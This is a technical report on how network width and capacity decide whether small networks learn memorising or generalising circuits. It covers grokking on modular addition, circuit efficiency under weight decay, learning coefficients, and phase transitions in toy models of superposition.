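# How model capacity decides which of several competing circuits a neural network uses

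## Circuits, capacity and what it means for a mechanism to switch

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which are tuned on examples during training until the function gives the right outputs. Often several settings of the weights give the right outputs, and they can do so by different methods. A network trained to add numbers might store every sum in its training examples, or it might carry out something equivalent to addition. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, have found both methods, sometimes in the same network at the same time. Several have also found that a network's size affects which method it learns. This matters in practice because researchers often study small networks in place of large ones, assuming that the two work in much the same way.

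### Basic terms

The networks in these studies are mostly small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, or simpler stacks of layers without attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a transformer's input. A layer's width is the number of units it contains. A wider network has more parameters and can store more. Capacity is how much a network can represent or store, and researchers measure it by width, by parameter count or in bits. To measure it in bits, they use random labels, which follow no rule, so the network can only learn them by storing them. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) uses this method and measures about 0.785 bits per parameter for a family of two-layer transformers.

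For each input the network produces one score per possible answer, called a logit, and its prediction is the answer with the highest logit. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum turns them into probabilities. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, averaged over the examples:

loss = −log( e^(correct logit) / sum of e^(logit) over all answers )

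With 113 possible answers and equal logits, the loss is log 113, or about 4.73. The loss can keep falling after every prediction is right, because accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, while the loss also depends on how much larger it is than the others.

Training makes many small changes to the weights to lower the loss on a set of examples, the training data. The experimenter keeps other examples, the held-out data, for testing. Most of the experiments also use weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Larger weights produce larger logits and so a lower loss, but they also increase the penalty, and training settles where the two effects balance.

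The interpretability review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation, whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are the flows of information between them. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) use the word more loosely, for any internal mechanism by which a network works, but they consider only circuits that run from the input to the logits. Such circuits are easier to compare because each has its own logits, and therefore its own accuracy and loss. In this report, "circuit" means a part of the network's computation that carries out an identifiable algorithm from input to output. A memorising circuit stores the training answers and fails on new inputs, while a generalising circuit computes the underlying rule and works on new inputs as well.

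A network can run two circuits at once. In Varma and colleagues' toy model, the network's logits are a weighted sum of the logits from a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, and training adjusts the two weights. Switching mechanisms then means shifting weight from one circuit to the other, and this shift can stop partway, leaving a mixture of the two.

### Modular addition and grokking

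Most of the controlled experiments use modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output a + b mod p, the remainder after dividing the sum by p. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, three hours after ten is one. With p = 113, a common choice, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 input pairs, few enough to test a network on all of them. The numbers are given as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to indicate that 5 lies between 4 and 6, so the network can learn the arithmetic only from the pattern of answers. The table of answers is small enough for a network to memorise, but it is also regular enough that the network can learn to compute it. Researchers distinguish the two methods by testing the network on pairs held out of training.

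Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported the behaviour that made such tasks popular. They trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of a dozen operation tables, including addition mod 97. In their best-known run, on division mod 97 with half the table as training data, training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy barely moved until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to reach the same level. They used the name grokking for a rise in held-out accuracy that comes long after training accuracy is near perfect.

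The first report doesn't show what capacity does, because all its networks had the same size (two layers, width 128, about 400,000 parameters outside the embeddings). It does show that the amount of data has a strong effect. The long delays were typical near the smallest training set from which a network generalised at all, and with more data the two accuracy curves ran closer together. On a table of permutations, the network needed less than half as much data with weight decay as with most other changes to the training procedure.

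In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the pairs, about 3,800. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, and held-out accuracy followed after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). They analysed the trained network and found a generalising circuit that represents each number as an angle and adds by rotation. Their networks did not grok without regularisation such as weight decay. The division run of Power and colleagues grokked without weight decay, so weight decay matters a great deal in some set-ups but cannot fully explain grokking.

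### The claim, and three routes to it

The claim examined here is that, when only a network's capacity varies and the task, data and training procedure stay fixed, the circuit that produces the answers may change at some size, and that loss and accuracy at that size may show no sign of the change. Mechanism switching is any change in which circuit produces a behaviour, whether model size, data or training time causes it. The crossover capacity is the size at which one circuit overtakes another.

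"Overtakes" can refer to efficiency, speed or feasibility. Under weight decay, the circuit that needs smaller weights to produce the same logits, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient one, tends to dominate by the end of training. Extra width may shrink the weights one circuit needs more than those the other needs. Speed is about which circuit forms first, and feasibility is about whether the network can represent the circuit at all.

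Feasibility is the easiest to state exactly, but it depends on the activation function as well as the number of units. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) studies two-layer networks that add m numbers mod p. Two hidden units are enough for an exact answer if they compute a sine. A network of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise, needs at least (m − p)/(p + 2) of them. For p = 113 and m = 1,000, the minimum is eight units. For the ordinary task of adding two numbers, the bound is negative and rules out nothing.

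A network also needs a minimum size to memorise its training data. Half of the division table mod 113 holds 6,328 examples of about 6.8 bits each, or some 43,000 bits in total, which by Song and Ye's figure would take roughly 55,000 parameters to store. Song and Ye found that networks with more than enough room to memorise still generalised without delay, so having room for a circuit does not mean that training will find it first. Consistent grokking began only at larger sizes, roughly where memorising random labels became faster than learning the rule. They also fitted laws of learning time for this pattern.

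The three routes can have opposite effects. Suppose three networks train on the same thousand examples, and each could use a lookup table or a rule. The numbers below are invented. "Weight size" means how large a circuit's weights must be to reach a given loss.

| Network | Room for the lookup table? | Steps to learn the table | Steps to learn the rule | Cost of the table | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
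| Narrow | No | – | 6,000 | – | 60 |
| Medium | Yes | 5,000 | 3,000 | 40 | 50 |
| Wide | Yes | 500 | 2,000 | 30 | 20 |

If an experimenter stops each run as soon as training accuracy reaches 100%, the medium network will use the rule and the wide one will use the lookup table, so the experimenter may conclude that capacity encourages memorising. Training the same two networks for a very long time under weight decay will reverse these results and may suggest the opposite conclusion. The narrow network will use the rule either way, because the table does not fit in it.

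Experiments on modular addition lend this example some support. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that larger networks can memorise more random answers but need fewer training examples before they end up generalising. On their interpretation, more capacity makes memorising more feasible while shifting the final cost in favour of the rule. Song and Ye found that larger networks also memorise faster. "Bigger models memorise more" could therefore mean that they can memorise more answers, that they memorise faster, or that they rely more on memorisation at the end of training. The capacity at which the two mechanisms cross over in cost may also be far from the capacity at which they cross over in speed.

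### Visible and silent switches

A network can switch from a memorising to a generalising circuit with little change in training loss, since both circuits give the right answers on the training data. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained twenty networks with one hidden layer of width 512 on addition mod 31 and examined updates 4,500 to 12,000, a window they had fixed in advance. During this window, every network classified all its training pairs correctly and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90%. They point out that perfect training accuracy does not determine the loss, which can take any value below log p (here p = 31) depending on the network's confidence. Their unusual update rule takes steps of fixed length, so the weights keep moving however small the gradient. The experiment therefore shows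 that features can change while the loss stays flat, but gives little evidence of how common this is.

Nanda and colleagues observed something similar with a standard optimiser. In their networks, the generalising circuit grew gradually before held-out accuracy jumped. The jump came when weight decay removed what remained of the memorising components. This kind of switch shows up in held-out data, though perhaps late.

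Two generalising circuits are harder to tell apart. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition mod 59 and found two different algorithms, named the clock and the pizza, among networks that all reached 100% held-out accuracy. Which algorithm a network used depended on its width and the strength of its attention mechanism. Two circuits that are correct on all 3,481 possible input pairs give identical answers, so telling them apart requires examining the logits or the internals. A switch between circuits is silent if it leaves loss and accuracy practically unchanged on both training and held-out data. Perfect accuracy before and after a switch does not quite prove that it is silent, since the two circuits may differ in confidence and hence somewhat in loss.

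Much of the experimental evidence on capacity concerns memorising and generalising circuits, partly because held-out accuracy is a convenient way to tell them apart. Huang and colleagues, for example, used it to decide which circuit a network relied on, although a method for identifying the generalising circuit directly already existed. Held-out accuracy is reasonable for their question, but it cannot detect a change from one generalising algorithm to another.

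Either kind of switch could make a small model a poor stand-in for a large one. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that any laboratory releasing a frontier model should also have to release a small "analog" with 0.5% to 5% of its parameters, so that outsiders can do safety and interpretability research on the analog and apply the results to the full model. They argue partly that capabilities change smoothly and predictably with size. This smoothness is well documented for the loss, and Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe how it falls as a power law in network size, data and computation. But a silent switch would by definition leave the loss curve unchanged, so a smooth curve is no evidence that the mechanism stayed the same. A switch between memorising and generalising would also go unnoticed if there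 were no held-out test or if the test questions had leaked into the training data.

Upadhyay and colleagues also cite more direct evidence from experiments in which a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour, still worked after transfer from a small language model to a larger one. In one case, the transferred vector cut the trigger rate of a planted backdoor from nearly 100% to under 5%. This supports using small models, though an intervention can transfer even when the whole circuit does not. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) reports partial circuit transfer across model sizes, strongest from a Llama-3 model with 1 billion parameters to one with 3 billion, and weaker across larger gaps. The steering experiments span at most an eightfold difference in size, from 1 billion to 8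 billion parameters, whereas the proposed analogs would be 20 to 200 times smaller than the models they stand for.

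## Theory: the weight cost of each circuit

Varma and colleagues explain the switch from memorising to generalising by what each circuit costs in weights. Their theory of circuit efficiency addresses the balance at the end of training and takes the order in which circuits form as given. It starts from the two terms of the total loss:

total loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) × (weight norm)²

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights, and α sets the strength of weight decay. Larger logits on the correct answers lower the first term, the cross-entropy, even after the network gets every training example right. With 113 possible answers and a logit of zero on each wrong one, raising the correct logit from 5 to 10 cuts the cross-entropy from 0.56 to 0.005. But larger logits require larger weights, which raise the second term, the weight decay penalty.

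Suppose a network contains two circuits that both give the right answers on the training data, but one is more efficient, meaning it needs less weight norm to produce the same logits. Strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other can reduce the weight-norm penalty without changing the logits. Gradient descent can therefore keep changing the network long after the training data has been fitted.

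### Three ingredients and a simulation

On this theory, three conditions together produce grokking. The task must allow a generalising circuit as well as a memorising one, the generalising circuit must be more efficient, and training must build it more slowly. To check that these are enough, Varma and colleagues built a simulation that contains no neural network. Each circuit is a fixed lookup table that gives a logit of 1 to its chosen answer and 0 to the rest. The two tables agree on the training examples, but on held-out examples the memorising table always picks a wrong answer. Training adjusts only the strengths w_G and w_M:

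logits = w_G × (generalising table) + w_M × (memorising table)

P_G and P_M are the weight norms of the generalising and memorising circuits at strength 1. Each circuit's strength is the product of two subweights. The gradient on one subweight is proportional to the other, so a circuit whose subweights start near zero grows slowly. In the main run, P_G was 1 and P_M was 2. The generalising circuit's subweights started at 0 and 0.005, and the memorising circuit's at 0 and 1. The memorising circuit grew first, but the generalising circuit became noticeable around step 2,500 and then largely replaced it, and both the held-out loss and the total weight norm fell.

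Raising P_G to 4 removed the generalising circuit's efficiency advantage, so that circuit never grew and held-out loss stayed high. Starting both circuits from the same subweights removed the delay, and held-out loss fell along with training loss. The case with no generalising circuit needs no simulation, because nothing in it could improve the held-out answers.

The experimenters set the efficiencies and speeds by hand, so the simulation cannot show that real networks have these properties. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) gives some evidence that they do. It tracked the weight norm in 20 training runs, and in all 14 runs with a clear delay, the norm was lower when the network generalised than when it had just memorised. The norm would fall in this way if a circuit that needs less weight norm replaced one that needs more, but weight decay also shrinks weights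 that belong to neither circuit.

### The best mixture, worked by hand

How far the efficient circuit displaces the other depends on an exponent, κ (kappa). In a stack of κ layers of ReLU units without biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. Making a circuit w times as strong therefore takes weights w^(1/κ) times as large. So Varma and colleagues set the norm of a circuit at strength w to P × w^(1/κ), where P is its norm at strength 1.

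Both tables give the same logits on the training data, so the cross-entropy depends only on the total w_G + w_M. For a given total, the best mixture minimises

P_G² w_G^(2/κ) + P_M² w_M^(2/κ)

If κ is below 2, the minimum lies where shifting a little strength from one circuit to the other no longer changes the penalty:

P_G² w_G^(2/κ − 1) = P_M² w_M^(2/κ − 1)

Rearranging gives

w_G / w_M = (P_M / P_G)^(2κ/(2 − κ))

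The table below shows the results for P_M = 2P_G, as in the main run. The last column sets the penalty for using the generalising circuit alone to 1.

| κ | Best w_G : w_M | Generalising share | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 : 1 | 80% | 0.80 |
| 1.2 (the simulation) | 8 : 1 | 89% | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 64 : 1 | 98.5% | 0.995 |
| 2 or more | all to the generalising circuit | 100% | 1 |

This agrees with Theorem D.4 in the appendix to Varma and colleagues' paper, which covers any number of circuits and a penalty on the q-th power of the weights (q = 2 for ordinary weight decay). When κ is below q, each circuit's strength is proportional to P^(−qκ/(q − κ)). When κ is at least q, every circuit except the most efficient has zero strength.

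The change at κ = 2 comes from the exponent 2/κ. When κ is below 2, each additional unit of strength requires more weight than the last, so splitting strength between two circuits lowers the total weight cost. For two circuits of norm 1 with κ = 1, an even split has a weight cost of 0.5, compared with 1 for a single circuit. When κ is above 2, each additional unit requires less weight than the last, so a single circuit has the lower weight cost. With κ = 3, the weight cost is 1.26 for an even split and still 1 for a single circuit.

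Even a one-layer transformer multiplies more than two weight matrices between input and output, so the theory, taken literally, predicts that the network will end up using only one circuit. Varma and colleagues leave open whether real networks use one circuit or a mixture, and in experiments described later they found a few runs that settled on a mixture. The formula for κ is best read as a rough model of how the required weights scale.

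### Why the loss can stay smooth

In the winner-takes-all case, suppose a training condition changes gradually, so that P_M² rises from 3 to 5 while P_G² stays at 4. The lowest available penalty for a fixed total logit rises with P_M² until P_M² reaches 4, then stays flat. At that point the network's best solution changes abruptly from pure memorising to pure generalising, but the penalty does not jump, because the minimum of two continuous curves is itself continuous and has at most a kink where they cross.

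In this model the cross-entropy is continuous too, because at the crossing both circuits have the same weight cost and so support the same logits. For real circuits, only the sum of cross-entropy and penalty is sure to be continuous. One circuit might fit slightly better but use slightly larger weights, and a switch would then appear as a small step in the cross-entropy that researchers usually plot. Held-out accuracy, however, flips in the simulation when w_G overtakes w_M.

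When κ is below 2, the mixture has no true jump, but it can still change steeply. If one circuit's norm is 10% higher than the other's, the lower-norm circuit is about 1.2 times as strong as the other at κ = 1, 1.8 times at κ = 1.5 and 37 times at κ = 1.9.

Proofs about other models show the same kind of behaviour. Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, study linear regression with far more features than examples, where only a few features matter. They split a solution into a sparse part and a dense part, penalize both, and gradually lower the penalty on the dense part. On one side of a threshold, the best solution recovers the true coefficients, while on the other it spreads over all the features and predicts no better than a model that always outputs zero. As the problem grows, the training error tends to zero on both sides.

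The effect of depth resembles the change at κ = 2. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) proves that competition between prediction error and model complexity produces continuous transitions in networks with one hidden layer and abrupt ones in deeper networks. These transitions concern the appearance of learned features, so the result is better support for the mathematics of abrupt change than for the specific account of two competing circuits.

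All these arguments concern the lowest point of the loss, which training may not reach. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) finds that weight decay gives deeper linear networks several local minima, and that the path of each run depends strongly on where it starts. A network might therefore keep its old circuit well past the point where another would give a lower loss.

### The critical dataset size

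The theory also explains why the generalising circuit should need less weight than the memorising one, provided there is enough data. Suppose a network has trained on D examples and the experimenter adds one more. If the existing circuit already answers the new example correctly, it needs no change. Otherwise, the network needs extra weight to fit the example. A generalising circuit always answers correctly, so P_G stays flat as D grows, whereas P_M rises because a memorising circuit nearly always needs the extra weight. Memorising presumably takes less weight for a handful of examples, so P_M and P_G should cross at some critical dataset size.

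A theorem about memorisation gives a lower bound on the rise. Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020), in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*, measure a network's total weight by multiplying each hidden unit's outgoing weight by the norm of its incoming weights and summing over the units. They prove that for some sets of n examples labelled +1 or −1, no two-layer ReLU network with a total weight below √n/8 can fit the labels even roughly. Since the sum of two numbers' squares is at least twice the product of the numbers, fitting these sets requires a squared weight norm of at least √n/4.

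If P_M² follows this floor, it doubles whenever the data quadruple. It would reach 10 at 1,600 examples, so a generalising circuit with P_G² = 10, measured on the same scale, would have the smaller value on any larger dataset. This critical dataset size would vary as the fourth power of P_G, so cutting P_G² by 10% would lower it by 19%. The theorem concerns arbitrary labels on points in continuous space, so these figures only illustrate the scaling in modular addition.

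The strength of weight decay should not affect the critical dataset size, because α multiplies both costs equally and cancels out of the comparison. Varma and colleagues' experiments on shrinking the training set, described in a later section, support this. But the cancellation requires both circuits to have the same κ. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a model in which one weak "core" feature determines the label and many random "nuisance" features help only with memorising. The core feature's contribution is the product of two weights, while each nuisance feature has a single weight, so their costs scale differently. In this model, weight decay above a certain strength eliminates the core feature.

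### Grokking without weight decay

Some networks grok without weight decay, including the one in Power and colleagues' division run, so weight decay can't be the only thing that favours the efficient circuit. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation, but they think the theory is incomplete rather than wrong. They suggest that gradient descent itself has a regularising effect that also favours generalising circuits, and that the speed of the switch depends on the sum of this effect and weight decay. Reducing weight decay would then slow grokking but not necessarily prevent it.

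Theorems about the normalised margin give this reply some support. The margin is the smallest gap, over all training examples, between the correct logit and the highest wrong one. The normalised margin is computed after rescaling the weights to a standard size, so it measures efficiency on the hardest example. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) shows that, in a broad class of networks, gradient descent without weight decay tends towards a large normalised margin once the network has fitted its data. *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves a matching result for weak weight decay, where the normalised margin of the lowest-loss solution approaches the largest possible value as α approaches zero. Without weight decay, however, the weight norm grows only as a power of the logarithm of training time, so the effect may be extremely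 slow.

In at least one set-up, measured grokking times suggest that any second effect besides weight decay is small. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), networks that learned modular addition and multiplication together grokked addition after about 16,000 steps with weight decay of 0.5, 45,000 with 0.2 and 98,000 with 0.1. These times are almost inversely proportional to weight decay, whereas a constant extra effect would have made them level off at low weight decay. The networks with no weight decay never grokked. The evidence is less clear in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), which used very small networks and addition mod 10 and reports grokking in 20% of runs without weight decay, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0.

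Gning and Dohmatob prove that grokking can occur without weight decay. In their model, this happens when there are fewer nuisance features than examples. The network then cannot fit the labels exactly using the nuisance features, so relying more on the core feature continues to reduce the training loss. This reliance grows slowly because the core feature's signal is weak. When there are more nuisance features than examples, the network can memorise the labels exactly, and held-out accuracy stays at chance. Limited capacity to memorise can therefore play the role that Varma and colleagues give to weight decay. The effect depends on whether the network can memorise the labels, rather than on how large its weights must be to do so.

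Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) challenge this account more directly in *When Data Falls Short*, concluding that grokking requires neither weight decay nor a falling weight norm. They trained a "student" network partly on the output probabilities of a "teacher" that had already grokked a related task. The student grokked without weight decay, on less data than ordinary training needs, and while its weight norm was rising. But the teacher's probabilities contain information that the correct answers alone do not, so the experiment did not test the usual competition between memorising and generalising. A rising norm is also compatible with growing efficiency, if the logits grow faster than the norm.

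Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, held the weight norm fixed throughout training. Their networks grokked at every norm in the main range they tried, so grokking does not require the norm to fall, but it took exponentially longer as the norm increased. This is compatible with the theory, because at a fixed norm the more efficient circuit still produces larger logits and a lower loss.

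*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) argues for a rival account, in which weight decay mainly prevents rounding errors and stops the network from lowering its loss merely by scaling up its logits. Weight decay would then keep learning going without necessarily favouring one circuit over another. Either effect would explain why weight decay speeds up grokking, and both could be present. The predicted crossing at a critical dataset size is better evidence for the efficiency account, because the rival account gives no obvious reason to expect it.

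### What width would have to change

Varma and colleagues define circuit efficiency without reference to model width. They treat the norms P_G and P_M as properties of the circuits, and all the transformers in their experiments had width 128. A crossover capacity follows only if both norms depend on width and their curves cross when plotted against it.

Wei and colleagues prove that the largest possible normalised margin never falls as a network gets wider, because a wide network can copy a narrow one and set its extra weights to zero. The same copying works for each circuit separately, so extra width cannot raise the minimum cost of either circuit. A crossover therefore requires one cost to fall more than the other.

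Suppose, with invented numbers, that the costs at width n are

P_G² = 10 + 300/n

P_M² = 12 + 60/n

At width 60, the memorising circuit has a weight cost of 13 and the generalising circuit has a weight cost of 15. At width 240, the weight costs are 12.25 and 11.25. The crossover capacity is 120, where both are 12.5. The crossover exists because the generalising circuit has the lower weight cost in a very wide network, but its weight cost rises more as the network narrows. If the memorising circuit's weight cost rose more, the generalising circuit could have the lower weight cost at every width, and there would be no crossover. Small errors in the weight costs can move the crossover a long way. Lowering the memorising circuit's weight cost by about 8% at every width roughly doubles the crossover capacity, because the two cost curves are nearly parallel where they meet.

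Bubeck and colleagues' lower limit of √n/8 on the total weight needed to memorise, where n is now the number of examples, holds at any width. They also construct networks that come within logarithmic factors of this limit with only modestly more hidden units than n divided by the input dimension. Another construction fits the data exactly with about as few units as possible, but on random data it needs more than n times the minimum total weight. The weight needed to memorise could thus be very high in a network with barely enough units and level off soon after width increases. Any crossover at larger widths would then come mainly from the generalising circuit needing less weight. However, the bounds leave constant factors open, and a crossover depends on those factors.

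In this extended theory, width also changes the critical dataset size. If extra width reduces the weight cost of the generalising circuit more than that of the memorising circuit, the generalising circuit needs fewer examples to have the lower weight cost. Later experiments find that the critical dataset size falls as networks get wider, which is consistent with this assumption but doesn't show that weight cost is the cause.

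Varma and colleagues acknowledge that weight norm is only one constraint on training. They also name two constraints directly related to width, which are bottlenecks, where a layer has too few dimensions for all the information it must carry, and interference, where circuits that share units disturb one another. The paper's formula adds the two circuits' penalties as if each circuit had its own weights. In a narrow network the circuits may have to share weights. Strengthening one would then raise the penalty for the other, and neither P_G nor P_M would be a fixed property of a single circuit.

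## Theory: solution complexity and the learning coefficient

Circuits differ in how large their weights must be, which weight norm measures, and also in how precisely training has to set those weights. A circuit that works over a wide range of weight settings fills more of the space of possible weights than one that needs exact values, so a partly random search is more likely to find it. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, formalizes this idea by assigning each solution a number called the learning coefficient, which plays the role that parameter count plays in ordinary statistics.

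### Why parameter count overstates complexity

Classical statistics assumes that every parameter has a single best value, so each extra parameter adds the same amount of complexity. Neural networks violate this assumption because many weight settings compute the same function. For example, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weight by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number does not change the function, because only the product of the two weights matters.

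The excess can be large. For example, a network without activation functions that maps 100 inputs to r hidden units and then to 100 outputs has 200r weights. There are r² independent ways of changing these weights that have no effect on the output, which leaves r(200 − r) that do. With r = 100, the network has 20,000 weights but only 10,000 independent ways of changing them that affect the output.

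### The volume of good settings

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, extended Watanabe's coefficient to individual solutions that training might reach. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's own loss. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. The constant c and the whole number m matter much less. A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, so the solution's weights can vary a lot with little effect on the loss.

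*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) illustrates the definition with the losses w² and a²b². The table adds two more losses for comparison, and each parameter in it ranges from −1 to 1.

| Loss | Settings with zero loss | Share of settings with loss below 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | a point | 1% | 1/2 |
| a² + b² | a point | 0.008% | 1 |
| a² (b has no effect) | a line | 1% | 1/2 |
| a²b² | two crossing lines | 5.6% | 1/2 |

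The last three losses all have two parameters, but only a² + b² has a coefficient equal to half that number, as a parameter count would suggest. The loss a²b² has an even larger volume than a² because its crossing lines give m = 2, which adds a logarithm to the formula.

Halving ε divides the volume by about 2^λ, so Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify weights whose loss is half as far from the best loss. The volume is also roughly the probability that randomly drawn weights land near the solution. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses that probability to define a related complexity measure that also applies to networks far from a minimum. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that if a region contains several solutions, its coefficient is the lowest of theirs, because the solution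 with that coefficient accounts for nearly all the volume at small ε.

For the linear network above, λ should be half the number of directions that matter, or r(200 − r)/2. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, estimated λ at 20 values of r. The estimates followed a curve of the predicted shape, but its coefficients were 13% to 14% below the theoretical ones.

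### Free energy and the crossover

The theory compares solutions by Bayesian inference. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over weight settings before any data arrive. It then multiplies each setting's prior density by the probability that setting assigns to the data, and rescales the result to get the posterior. A setting with average cross-entropy loss L on n examples assigns the data a probability of e^(−nL).

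Consider the region around one solution. Settings whose loss exceeds the solution's by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing, because the exponential makes them negligible. The remaining settings have a volume of about (1/n)^λ. The region's total is therefore roughly e^(−nL) × n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is the free energy:

F = nL + λ log n

The posterior puts most of its probability on the region with the lowest free energy. The formula leaves out constants and terms that grow more slowly than log n.

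Since nL grows faster than λ log n, a small advantage in loss eventually outweighs any disadvantage in complexity. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.001 lower than a simple one and a learning coefficient 10 higher. With 10,000 examples, its lower loss reduces its free energy by 10 and its complexity adds 92, so nearly all the probability is on the simple solution. With a million examples, the figures are 1,000 and 138, and nearly all the probability is on the complex one. The favored solution changes near n = 117,000, where 0.001n = 10 log n.

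If the two losses are equal, which is the case that matters for silent switches, there is no such flip. The solution with the lower coefficient has the lower free energy at every n, apart from the neglected constants, and the odds in its favour grow as n raised to the difference in coefficients. A difference of 10 gives odds of 10^30 to 1 at n = 1,000.

Memorising and generalising circuits, however, have matching losses only on the training data, whereas Watanabe's theory assumes that new examples keep arriving. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by studying the loss on one fixed training set, where both circuits can have a loss close to zero.

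### The toy model of superposition

Few networks are simple enough for exact calculation of these quantities. One that is comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The network compresses a list of features (here simply input numbers, most of which are zero at any moment) into a smaller hidden layer and then tries to reconstruct the list:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

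Each column of W is the direction in the hidden layer that represents one feature. A network with fewer hidden dimensions than features can either leave out some features or store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

Three features are enough to show the effect of width. Suppose each is 0 or 1, they rarely occur together, and there are no biases. With one hidden dimension, two features can take opposite directions, +1 and −1. When either occurs alone, it sends a negative signal to the other's output, which the ReLU removes. No direction is left for the third feature, so the best the network can do is ignore it. With two hidden dimensions, all three features can share the plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. Each is then reconstructed perfectly when it occurs alone, but two that occur together each come out at half strength.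 With three dimensions, each feature has its own dimension and this error disappears.

How often features occur also matters. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one hidden dimension, varying how common the features were and how much an error on the second one counted. Depending on these settings, the network ignored the second feature, represented both features in the one dimension, or represented only the second. The boundaries between these outcomes appeared sharp. A simple calculation helps explain why. If each feature occurs independently with probability s and errors on both count equally, ignoring one feature gives an average loss of s, while sharing the dimension gives 2s², because sharing fails only when both features occur at once. Sharing therefore gives the lower loss whenever s is below one half.

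Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, varied the width of a much larger version, with 10,000 equally common features, about 50 of which were active at a time. In narrow networks, some features were represented by directions of substantial length while the rest had lengths near zero, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. The represented group grew with width until it included every feature. It always contained more features than there were dimensions, so some features always had to share dimensions. Giving each feature its own dimension would require a width of 10,000.

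Guo and colleagues explain the width at which every feature is represented by comparing two costs. Ignoring a feature costs the same at any width, whereas representing it causes interference with the others, and this cost falls roughly in proportion to 1/width. The costs cross at a width of order

E × log(N/E)

where N is the number of features and E the average number active at once. For their main experiment this gives about 265, up to a constant factor. The result is a crossover capacity in the strict sense, derived from a cost that depends on width. It is not silent, however. The loss falls slowly with width below the crossover and roughly as 1/width above it, so a plot of loss against width bends there. The switch also concerns which features the network represents, and these are only the ingredients of a circuit.

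### Predicted and observed transitions

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares the Bayesian posterior with actual training in a version of the toy model with six features and two hidden dimensions. Only one feature is active at a time. In the main solutions, if each feature's direction is drawn as an arrow in the plane, the tips of the arrows are the corners of a regular polygon. The pentagon solution represents five features and ignores the sixth, while the hexagon solution represents all six.

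| Solution | Loss | λ | Half the squared weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 | 3.62 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 6.38 |

Each of these coefficients is half the number of parameter directions that affect the loss. The network has 18 parameters, so the coefficient would be 9 if every direction affected the loss. Rotating the whole hexagon doesn't change the loss, which removes one direction and gives 8.5. In the pentagon, the two weights and the bias of the ignored feature can also vary within limits without changing the loss, which removes three more directions and gives 7.

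The hexagon has the lower loss and the higher coefficient, so the posterior should move from the pentagon to the hexagon as n grows. Chen and colleagues also included a constant that comes from their prior, a normal distribution centred on zero. Setting the two free energies equal gives

0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

and the solution is n = 601. When they drew samples from the posterior, the pentagon gave way to the hexagon between 600 and 700 examples. The agreement is good, but it depends on the constant. Without the 2.75, the predicted crossover would be about 445. Any crossover calculated from losses and coefficients alone, including the figure of 117,000 above, could be off by a similar proportion if the constants are large compared with λ log n.

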